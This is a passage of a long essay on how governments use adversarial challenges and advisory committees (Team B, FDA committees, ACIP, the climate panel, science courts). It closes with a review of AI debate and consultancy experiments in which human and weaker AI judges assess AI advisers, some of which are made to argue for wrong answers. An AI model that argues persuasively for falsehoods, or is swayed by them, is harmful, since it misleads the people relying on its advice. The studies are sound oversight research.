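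Even a devil's advocate who privately agreed with the assigned position had less effect than someone who dissented without being asked. People may find it easier to discount an argument when they know that somebody asked for it. However, Nemeth measured the ideas that people produced, not whether they reached a correct answer.

Other experiments partly support this. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and tracked what information they asked for. Groups whose members really disagreed were less likely to seek only information that supported the option they favoured, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. But in 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with an appointed critic made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. An assigned opponent, whether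 an officer or an AI debater told which side to argue, is therefore probably better than none.

These findings are in tension with the senators' criticism of Team B. Its members believed what they were saying, as Nemeth recommends. But they had also spent years in public disputes about Soviet policy, and several would have been embarrassed to find that the estimates were right. Sincere dissenters tend to have a stake in the answer, and replacing them with people who have none tends to make the dissent unconvincing. One way to reduce the problem is to choose sincere dissenters who disagree with the official view in different directions. The presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure recommended something like this in 2005, when it called for contrarian teams but complained that Team B's only contrarian idea had been to take a harder line.

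### Missiles in 1998 and Iraq in 2002

Mitchell, who studies argument and debate, traces two later exercises to the example of Team B. One was a commission that Congress set up under Donald Rumsfeld to assess the threat from ballistic missiles. In 1995 the intelligence agencies had estimated that no new country could hit the 48 contiguous states with a missile for at least fifteen years. The Rumsfeld Commission reported in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could do so within about five years of deciding to, and that the United States might not know of the decision for several of those years. Six weeks later North Korea fired a rocket over Japan with a third stage that American analysts had not expected.

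Mitchell calls the commission's warning a false alarm, because neither country had an intercontinental missile by 2003. North Korea did not test one until 2017, so the agencies' estimate of fifteen years was closer. But the commission had counted its five years from a decision to build a missile, which might be secret, so no date could prove the warning wrong. This made it easier to defend but less useful, since a government planning its defences needs to know how likely that decision is.

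The commission's membership was broader than Team B's, although Mitchell presents it as a repeat of 1976. Its nine members included Rumsfeld; Paul Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B; and the physicist Richard Garwin, a well-known critic of missile defence. All nine signed the report. Supporters of missile defence then used the report to argue for their programme, and Garwin protested that it had not recommended one. A balanced panel can make a report more credible and still have no control over how others use it.

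The second exercise hardly involved a contest. After the September 2001 attacks, Pentagon officials set up the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group to study connections between terrorist organisations and the states that might support them. It began with two people, Michael Maloof and David Wurmser, neither of whom was trained in intelligence analysis, according to Mitchell. They searched secret reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and staff advised readers of a cautious CIA paper on the subject to use its facts and ignore its interpretation.

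In August 2002 the staff presented their findings to Rumsfeld, by then defence secretary. The presentation included a claim that one of the 11 September hijackers had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague, and a slide that criticised the CIA for demanding too high a standard of proof. On 15 August they gave the presentation to George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, without that slide. They restored it when they briefed senior White House staff on 16 September, two days before the CIA issued its own report. Tenet did not learn of the White House briefing until March 2004.

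The official commission on the September attacks later concluded that the Prague meeting had not taken place, and found no evidence that Iraq and al-Qaeda had worked together on attacks against the United States. Douglas Feith, the official responsible for the group, maintained that its staff were policy advisers who had only questioned the CIA's work. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general decided that their activities had been lawful but inappropriate. It was reasonable to question the CIA, especially as its official estimate of Iraq's weapons that same autumn proved badly wrong. The group's fault was that it hid its criticism from the people who could have answered it, so the White House did not hear their reply.

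### Design choices and what a few cases can prove

The exercises differed in several ways that an organiser can control.

| Exercise | Who picked the challengers | Stake in the answer | Type of question | Who heard the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical panels, 1976 | CIA, with the advisory board | Less apparent | Technical | Both sides and the board |
| Objectives panel, 1976 | Pipes, with CIA approval | Strong public views | Intentions | Both sides, the board and the press |
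| Israeli department | Military intelligence | Paid to disagree | Mostly intentions | Senior decision-makers |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Leaders in Congress | Mixed | Both | Congress and the public |
| Pentagon group, 2001–2002 | Pentagon policy officials | Worked for advocates of war | Secret links between groups | Senior officials, partly without the CIA |

The comparison within the 1976 exercise is the most informative, because the three panels had the same sponsor, the same opponents and the same few months. The two technical panels were more constructive than the third, which assessed Soviet intentions. Outside challenges may suit technical questions better, since a dispute about a missile's accuracy can depend on a measurement, whereas evidence about intentions leaves more room for what people already believe. But the technical panels also had less partisan members, so the comparison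 cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of who was chosen. It also cannot show how much better the third panel would have done against senior analysts, who might, for example, have forced it to defend the submarine forecast.

Who selects the challengers probably matters most when the selectors already want a particular answer, as critics alleged of the US Department of Energy's climate panel in 2025. In all three of Mitchell's cases, the challengers argued that a threat was greater than the agencies believed. Nobody appointed a team in 2002 to argue that Iraq had no forbidden weapons, although that team would have been right. A government that calls for a challenge only when it dislikes an estimate will correct errors in only one direction.

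Team B shows that challengers can influence a government even when most of their forecasts are wrong, and the technical panels show that outsiders and official analysts can argue productively. These cases do not show how often either happens. Mitchell deliberately chose exercises that had broken the rules of fair debate, so we cannot assume their failures are typical. Newspapers are also much less likely to report an exercise that quietly improves an estimate than one that ends in a public quarrel.

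An agency could get better evidence by choosing at random which of its estimates face an outside challenge, then scoring the forecasts in all of the estimates, whether or not they were challenged. Collecting enough forecasts would take a long time. If challenges raised the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts from 70% to 80%, which would be a large improvement, the agency would need about 290 forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

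## The record of scientific advisory committees

Whoever picks a panel's members can influence what it concludes, as critics said of Team B's one-sided membership. The US Congress tried to limit that influence with the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which was meant to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions, according to The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump’s climate agenda*. The Act covers roughly a thousand committees.

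Federal judge Brian Murphy sets out the rules on membership in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling on the government's vaccine advisers. A committee must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and suited to its task. The agency must also prevent inappropriate influence by special interests and the official who makes the appointments. It normally has to announce meetings, hold them in public, and let people read the minutes and working papers. Under separate ethics rules, members disclose their financial interests, and the agency can exclude a member with a conflict or grant a waiver.

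These safeguards give outsiders some of the evidence that Goldman's novice lacks, especially about experts' interests and how they answer objections. But Congress did not define which points of view count, and a balanced committee can still be wrong. The Act also does not require committees to explain their conclusions, although some do. For example, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends how Americans should use vaccines, adopted a standard framework for showing how it gets from the evidence to a recommendation and what else it considered.

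### How often the drug regulator follows its committees

The longest statistical record comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. Before a difficult decision, it can convene a committee of mostly outside experts. The members read analyses by the company and FDA staff, question both in public, and vote on questions the FDA wrote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

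The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually follows its advisory committees' votes. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, and in 75% of those cases it was stricter than the committee, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, a summary by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the FDA's action matched 262 of 298 votes (88%) on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. In their data, however, the FDA was usually the more lenient side when it disagreed with a committee.

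Most of this apparent contradiction arises because the researchers tracked the FDA's actions for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA had done within a year, while Daval and colleagues also looked at what it had done by November 2022. Their figures for votes on new drugs show how much the longer period matters.

| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
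|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

When the FDA approved a drug, it typically did so 74 days after a favourable vote or 700 days after an unfavourable one. The company may have had new evidence by the time of these later approvals, so many of them did not necessarily overrule the committee on the facts it had seen. But the FDA asked a committee to vote again on only eight drugs. Six of these had lost the first vote, all eight won the second, and the FDA approved them all.

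### Why agreement is not accuracy

The 88% match is high partly because the committees and the FDA both say yes to most drugs. Of the new drugs in the right-hand column, the committees favoured 71% and the FDA eventually approved 78%. If the two had decided at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 62% of the time.

Daval and colleagues suggest that the rest of the agreement may arise because the advisers persuade the FDA, because they predict what it was going to do anyway, or because the agency organises meetings to favour the decision it wants. The advisers and the agency also read the same trials, so they could easily make the same mistake.

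Suppose the committee and the FDA are each right about 80% of drugs. If they judged independently, they would agree on 68% of drugs, and their agreement would raise the chance of a correct decision to 94%, as in the earlier example of two equally good experts. If they instead agree on 88%, they must both be right about 74% of drugs and both wrong about 14%. Their agreement then raises the chance of a correct decision only to

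0.74 ÷ 0.88 = 84%.

The 80% figure is invented, because nobody knows how often either is right. The calculation still shows that more agreement can make each opinion less useful as a check on the other.

The FDA writes the questions for its advisory committees, chooses which drugs to refer to them, and can bring in temporary members for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' majority 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is little evidence that the FDA packs its committees. Its power to avoid consulting them looks more important. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that committees had reviewed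 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 but only 6% of those approved in 2021.

Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimate accuracy more directly by combining transcripts of FDA meetings with a statistical model of how members learn from each other. They find that deliberation makes decisions significantly more accurate. Their estimate depends on the model being right, because it is based on what members said and how they voted, not on what later happened to patients.

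Nobody seems to have checked a large set of committee votes against how patients later fared. One obstacle is that patients outside trials never take a drug the FDA rejects, so a mistaken rejection leaves hardly any evidence. Individual cases are also mixed. Advisers voted against the weight-loss drug lorcaserin in 2010 and for it in 2012. The FDA had it withdrawn in 2020, after a trial with 12,000 people found cancer in 7.7% of those who took it and 7.1% of those who took a placebo. The first vote looks better in hindsight, though the difference in cancer rates is small. In 2019 a committee advised the FDA to delay approving selinexor, a treatment for a blood cancer, until a larger trial had finished. The FDA approved it anyway, and the trial later showed that the drug slowed the disease.

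Even these cases hardly settle whether the votes were reasonable, because a vote to approve combines a forecast about a drug with a judgment about which risks are acceptable. The FDA could ask members for the forecast separately, for example as the probability that the next trial will succeed, and score their answers against the results, as the forecasting tournaments do.

### Aducanumab

The most controversial recent disagreement concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that removes amyloid plaques, the protein deposits that build up in patients' brains. In 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials early because they seemed certain to fail. The company then analysed additional data and found that, in one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. It found no benefit in the other trial, which had the same design.

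In November 2020, FDA officials who favoured the drug joined Biogen in presenting the evidence to a committee, while the FDA's own statistician argued that the trials did not show a benefit. Ten of the eleven members voted against the drug and the other was uncertain, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, and three members resigned. One was Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who called the approval possibly the FDA's worst in memory. Kesselheim also co-authored the 2023 study of committee votes, so he had a personal stake in the subject.

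The FDA approved the drug without disputing the committee's reading of the trials. It used a procedure called accelerated approval, which requires only that a drug affect something reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Officials decided that removing plaques met this test, and they pointed to how few treatments patients had. But they had told the committee that they were not relying on plaques as evidence that the drug worked, so the committee never voted on the argument they used to approve it.

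Later evidence did not settle whether aducanumab worked either. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for the drug only within clinical trials, and few patients took it. In 2024 Biogen discontinued it and ended the trial that would have tested whether it worked. Two similar drugs have modestly slowed Alzheimer's disease in large trials, which lends some support to the FDA's reasoning about plaques but does not show that aducanumab worked.

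Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in 2023 that committees were meant to give advice, not to produce "gladiator votes", and that full-time civil servants should decide on approval. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a consumer newsletter, quotes the remark and argues for keeping the votes or adding more. Califf was right that a discussion contains more information than a vote count, but the public could see that something unusual had happened with aducanumab largely because it could compare the FDA's decision with the committee's vote.

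### What inquiries into failures recommended

Official inquiries into failed advice are more informative about how committees go wrong. They can demand private papers and question the people involved, but, like the study of wrongful convictions, they cover only failures.

Lord Phillips's inquiry into BSE, which reported in October 2000, found that the government had not lied about the risk to people. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and feared that the public would overreact, so they campaigned to reassure people. Southwood's panel had warned that the implications would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong, but officials kept citing the assessment without the warning. They also treated the assessment as settled when new evidence should have prompted them to review it. When the government announced in March 1996 that BSE had probably infected people, many felt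 betrayed.

Phillips concluded that trust depends on openness, which includes admitting uncertainty. The inquiry recommended that committees publish their advice with the reasons for it, and that departments employ enough experts of their own to understand those reasons and judge whether they seem sound. The second recommendation was meant to address the habit of virtually delegating policy to a committee. A department's own experts may notice that a forecast rests on one person's calculation, although their presence does not let a minister verify the advice.

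The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, which no serious study supported. When Indian scientists disputed this, the IPCC's chairman dismissed their work as "voodoo science", and the IPCC did not admit the error until January 2010. This led the United Nations and the IPCC to ask the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures that year.

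The council's reviewers found that people who checked the draft had questioned the glacier passage, and that the authors had not dealt properly with their comments. They recommended giving review editors more power to insist that authors answer comments, setting up a procedure for correcting errors after publication, and adopting a policy on conflicts of interest. They also criticised how authors used the IPCC's scales for uncertainty. One summary had stated with high confidence, on little evidence, that farm yields in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. The reviewers wanted authors to state how much evidence they had and how far it agreed, and to give numerical probabilities only where the evidence was good enough. American intelligence reports make a similar distinction between confidence and likelihood.

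The IPCC adopted an error procedure and a conflicts policy in 2011. The review shows why having many checkers is not enough. Reviewers had noticed the problem, but nobody made the authors respond.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its main plan assumed influenza. Hallett blamed this partly on groupthink. Officials had asked the advisory groups narrow questions and given them too little freedom to raise others. Ministers heard too small a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. Hallett recommended that governments bring in outside experts as "red teams" to challenge plans, and that they create an independent body to advise on preparing for emergencies.

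A second report, in November 2025, examined decisions made during the pandemic. It praised the speed and quality of advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), but found that ministers had not told the group clearly what their aims were. It also recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly. When the pandemic began, SAGE was publishing neither its minutes nor a full list of its members, although Phillips had called for openness twenty years earlier.

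It is hard to tell from outside whether advisers agree because the evidence is overwhelming or because nobody wants to object, so it is easy to blame groupthink after a failure. It is more informative to ask whether anyone had both the information and the permission to raise the missing question. By that test, the inquiry's criticism of narrow remits is well supported, because an expert whom officials ask only about influenza has no obvious occasion to say that another virus might need a different plan.

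### The vaccine committee

A government can also change the advice it gets by changing who gives it. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He announced the first replacements two days later.

Kennedy gave his reasons in a newspaper article, *Restore Public Trust in Vaccines*. He wrote that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine". He also complained that its working groups met in private, and pointed out that without the dismissals the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. He thought the problem was probably a system that rewarded agreement with industry, rather than corrupt members.

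Some of this had a basis. Kennedy cited a 2000 congressional investigation, which found that four of the eight members who voted in 1997 on guidelines for a rotavirus vaccine had ties to companies developing rival vaccines. The manufacturer later withdrew the vaccine because of a serious side effect. But reported conflicts had since become less common. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, a letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, covers meetings from 2000 to 2024. The share of ACIP members who reported a conflict fell from 42.8% to 5.0%, according to AJMC's *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees at Historic Lows* (2025).

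At his confirmation hearing, Kennedy had said that 97% of members had conflicts, as CIDRAP reports in *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*. In the article he said, more accurately, that a 2009 audit had found omissions on 97% of disclosure forms. Most of these were paperwork errors, according to NPR (2025). His claim that the committee had never recommended against a vaccine was wrong. It withdrew its recommendation for the rotavirus vaccine in 1999, and in 2016 it advised against a nasal flu vaccine that was working poorly. Advisers who have spent their careers on vaccines may still share assumptions that financial disclosure forms would not reveal.

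The new committee soon gave different advice. It voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, stopped routinely recommending Covid-19 vaccines, and voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide whether to vaccinate a baby against hepatitis B when the mother tests negative for the virus. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical organisations from the working groups, calling them special interests. In January 2026 health officials cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

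The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and in March 2026 Murphy blocked the January change, the three votes and 13 of the 15 current appointments. He found that only six of the 15 members appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had normally taken about two years, with public calls for applicants, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee. This time it had taken less than four months, even on the most generous reading. The government argued that the panel was balanced and had a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy answered that a committee of non-experts cannot represent the points of view within the relevant field.

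Woodward and Zorn (2026), making the government's case on appeal in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, argue that the appointments changed nothing by themselves, because recommendations take effect only when the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them. They also argue that the ruling gives judges a template for assessing the credentials of advisers throughout the government. The second argument has some force, because Murphy was a layperson judging expertise from public biographies, much as judges do when they screen expert witnesses. However, he also had two things a judge can check without knowing anything about vaccines: the committee's own charter, which specifies what its members should know, and a selection process that officials had skipped without explanation.

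The ruling left ACIP with too few members to act. At an appeal hearing on 6 October 2026, one judge said it was hard to know what harm the block on appointments was meant to address (Raymond 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). By then the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The government had not appealed against the other parts of Murphy's order. But in August President Trump had signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children (Law360, *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*). Kennedy was also looking for members for a second vaccine committee, which last met in 2024 (Roll Call 2026, *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee*). The safeguards had stopped the new ACIP's advice from taking effect, but they could not make the government seek advice elsewhere.

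### The climate panel

In the other case, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, formed a new group in 2025, asking five researchers known for doubting mainstream assessments of climate risk to review the science. Their report came out on 29 July. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it to support a proposal to withdraw its 2009 "endangerment finding", which held that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare and was the basis for regulating them.

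Wright said he had chosen the five members for their rigour and honesty and had not controlled their conclusions. He wanted more open debate on a subject he thought the media often distorted, and his department invited public comments on the report. One member, the physicist Steven Koonin, had argued in 2017 that climate science needed a "red team" to challenge its consensus. Critics said that the 2025 exercise had no opposing team. Gretchen Goldman, head of the Union of Concerned Scientists, called it a "sham report" by "five known climate deniers", in a statement quoted by S&P Global. More than 85 climate scientists published a long rebuttal, and in September the National Academies concluded that the evidence behind the 2009 finding had only grown stronger.

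As with Team B, the way the members were chosen makes their agreement very weak evidence. If one in ten climate researchers shared the panel's doubts, five picked at random would all share them only once in 100,000 draws. It is still reasonable to pay sceptics to look for mistakes in a consensus, but decision-makers then need to hear other scientists' replies before acting. The EPA published its proposal before most climate scientists had seen the report.

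The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025. The government argued that the law did not apply because it exempts groups that only exchange facts or information with an official. Judge William Young rejected this argument in September but refused to issue an injunction, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. Wright had already disbanded the group. In January 2026 Young ruled that the group had been an advisory committee and that the Energy Department had broken the law, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). By then the government had disclosed the group's records, and Young dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of evidence that it had broken the same law, according to the database.

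The plaintiffs demanded that the EPA drop its proposal, but the agency completed the withdrawal in February 2026, relying mainly on a narrower reading of its legal powers. The lawsuit made the records public and led to a ruling, but too late to affect how the government used the report.

### A court for scientific facts

The physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967 that scientists on opposite sides should argue before other scientists. The idea became known as the science court, and a task force set up under President Ford worked out a procedure in 1976. Kantrowitz wanted to separate questions of fact from questions of policy, and the people who judged the facts from those who argued about them.

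Each side would appoint a scientist to manage its case and list the factual claims it considered important. The other side would accept or challenge each claim, and the two sides would try to agree on wording. Only the remaining disputes would go to a public hearing, where each side would present evidence and cross-examine the other. The judges would be respected scientists from neighbouring fields, acceptable to both sides, with no stake in the dispute. They would then publish what they thought the facts were and how uncertain those facts remained, without saying what the government should do.

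This partly answers Learned Hand's objection to having jurors choose between experts. A chemist judging a dispute about toxicology can follow more of the argument than a juror, and is less likely than a toxicologist to have taken a side. It also gives both sides the right of reply that Phillips's officials and the IPCC's authors lacked or ignored. The exchange of written claims may be the most useful part, because it could show that the sides disagree about much less than they appear to.

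The best-known attempt to hold a science court never reached a hearing. In the late 1970s, Minnesota farmers were resisting a high-voltage power line across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court on its health effects, but the sides could not agree on the terms. Many of the farmers objected to losing land for electricity they did not think the region needed, an objection that a court limited to health would not have considered. Kantrowitz later organised a few small exercises at Dartmouth College, but no government has used the procedure regularly in its decisions. A side that is already winning politically has little reason to take part, and officials may not want a published verdict that makes their preferred policy harder to defend.

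Many scientists also disliked the idea, and some feared that advocates would exaggerate and that the public would treat a provisional judgment as final. The deeper objection is that facts and values are hard to separate. Whether aducanumab removes plaques is a factual question, but whether plaque removal is good enough evidence to sell the drug depends on how bad it would be to approve a useless drug or reject a useful one. Even choosing which claims to put before the court can favour one side.

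Some factual questions are also beyond any practical test. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called these "trans-scientific" in 1972. He estimated that an experiment to test directly whether a very low dose of radiation raised the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent would need about 8 billion mice. Judges in a science court could honestly say only that nobody knows. The decision would then depend on which side had the burden of proof, as it does in the models of adversarial procedure, and assigning that burden is a choice for politicians.

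Kantrowitz could reply that a rough separation is still useful, because without one scientists mix their political preferences into their advice and a decision-maker cannot tell where the science stops. This seems right for disputes about something measurable, such as the accuracy of a missile, where Team A and the outside technical panels argued productively. It is much less convincing for a question such as whether a food is safe.

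### What committees do besides finding facts

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and the state, doubts that any successful committee keeps science separate from policy. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advice to the FDA and the EPA, Jasanoff argues that advisers constantly negotiate where science ends and policy begins. They also work to deadlines on questions that ordinary research has not settled. The best they can usually offer is what Jasanoff calls "serviceable truth": knowledge that is scientifically acceptable, can support a decision, and lets the people at risk be confident that their interests were not sacrificed to wait for an impossible certainty.

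On this view, a committee also gives a decision legitimacy, and who sits on it matters even when other members would reach the same conclusion. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, similarly suggests that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy but avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. However, a committee can have legitimacy without being accurate, because people may be reassured by how careful it sounds rather than how careful it is. Public reassurance about BSE, for example, was effective until people started to fall ill.

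In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that advisers can choose. A pure scientist reports research without regard to its use, and a science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, while an honest broker sets out the range of options and what each would involve. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which advisers present a policy preference as if it followed from the science alone. A committee with varied members is usually better placed than one expert to act as an honest broker, because its members will think of different options.

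Advisers who honestly misunderstand their role can do as much damage as those with a hidden agenda. Southwood later said that the BSE panel had considered recommending that cattle brains be kept out of human food, but had thought the idea a "no-goer" because the agriculture ministry already found its other proposals revolutionary. The panel was guessing about politics, although the government had asked it about disease. Its report left out the option, so ministers could reasonably have concluded that the panel considered a ban scientifically unnecessary.

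## Experiments in which people and weaker models judge AI advisers

The ministers who received the Southwood report had one panel's advice and no opposing case, and nobody can now say whether an opponent would have helped. Researchers can test whether an opponent helps when the adviser is an AI. They can ask many people the same question, let some hear the adviser alone and others hear it argue against an opponent, and count how many in each group answer correctly.

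### How the experiments work

Researchers need questions with known answers, so that they can score the judge, and an adviser who knows more than the judge. Some create this gap by hiding information from the judge. For example, the adviser reads a short story, and the judge has to answer a question about it using only the adviser's arguments and quotations. Others hide nothing, but use a strong model as the adviser and a weaker model, or a person who doesn't know the subject, as the judge. In both designs, the judge chooses between two answers after a debate or a consultancy. Many researchers also test how the judge answers without an adviser.

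Consultancy is deliberately harsher than ordinary advice. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed it to imitate the worst case, in which training has taught a system to sound right whether or not it is. The consultant therefore has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who accepts all the advice of an ordinary adviser that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but someone who always accepts the consultant's answer will be right only 50% of the time. Some researchers use a more realistic version called open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

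Results from 2023 and 2024 depended largely on whether the judge could see the evidence. Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue about stories the judges had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, but the two methods did equally well when GPT-4 did the arguing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that people judging AI advisers were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% on their own. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the verdicts more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on nine kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but when the debaters had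 no information the judge lacked, it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

### A test with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also used human judges, but this time no evidence was hidden. They analysed 507 judgments by people recruited online. The questions came from 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research into such flights and then concluded they were not viable.

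Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence out of 100. Next, they either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one statement. Most of them then chose between the same two statements again. The table shows numbers of people, converted from the published percentages.

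| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, judging alone | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI systems | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | 18 | 14 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 157 (48.5%) | 190 (58.6%) | 58 | 25 |

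The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged a debate alone, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 for debate.

The debate group happened to start ten points behind, which exaggerates the contrast. The final scores were 57.6% and 48.8%, and groups this small would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. The low start also made some improvement likely. If the 23 people in the debate group who changed their answers had been chosen at random, the group would still have gained about four right answers on net, because more of its members had started out wrong than right. The actual net gain was 15. The last row of the table shows a smaller gain, of about ten points, but it is a better estimate of the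 effect because it is based on 324 people.

Even so, people who had just read a debate were wrong about four times in ten, compared with five in ten for random guessing. The task was hard by design, since the false statements were meant to be plausible and nobody was allowed to look anything up. Confident verdicts were somewhat more reliable. Among people who judged a debate and put their confidence at 75 or more, 74% were right. A decision-maker could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

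People's accuracy depended heavily on what they believed beforehand. Of the 92 people who judged alone, 45 had answered the general question wrongly. The debate raised this group's accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below half. The other 47 improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. The first group had more room to improve, and neither change was statistically significant by itself. It is also unclear whether anyone learned much about the wider subject. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology, and 58.4% were right, which could easily be chance.

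### Three judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether panels would do better. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, without having the groups meet. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the best result for human judges in the study. But after the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority, which is weak evidence that weighting helps.

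Simple arithmetic predicts most of the benefit of voting. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.586, the accuracy of all 324 people after a debate, the formula gives 63%, almost exactly what the majority vote achieved. It gives less than p whenever p is below one half, so voting makes a group less accurate than its average member if its members are usually wrong. In the groups where most members had answered the general question wrongly, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate.

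Discussion did not improve accuracy. In one condition, people met in an online chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An organiser who wants accuracy might therefore do better to collect votes without a discussion.

### Weaker AI judges

People are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use weaker AI models as judges. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy did not change significantly for three other commercial models. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

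Most of these models had less room to improve than people did, because they had probably been trained on the relevant facts and began with far higher scores. Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false general belief so that they would start out wrong. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. However, the researchers had told the model both to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The result may therefore reflect how the model handles conflicting instructions more than how it would handle a real mistake.

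Using panels of AI judges did not help either. Voting among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gave no significant gain. When the copies discussed a case, those in the minority often gave way to the majority, at least as readily when they were right as when they were wrong.

### When a critic is useful

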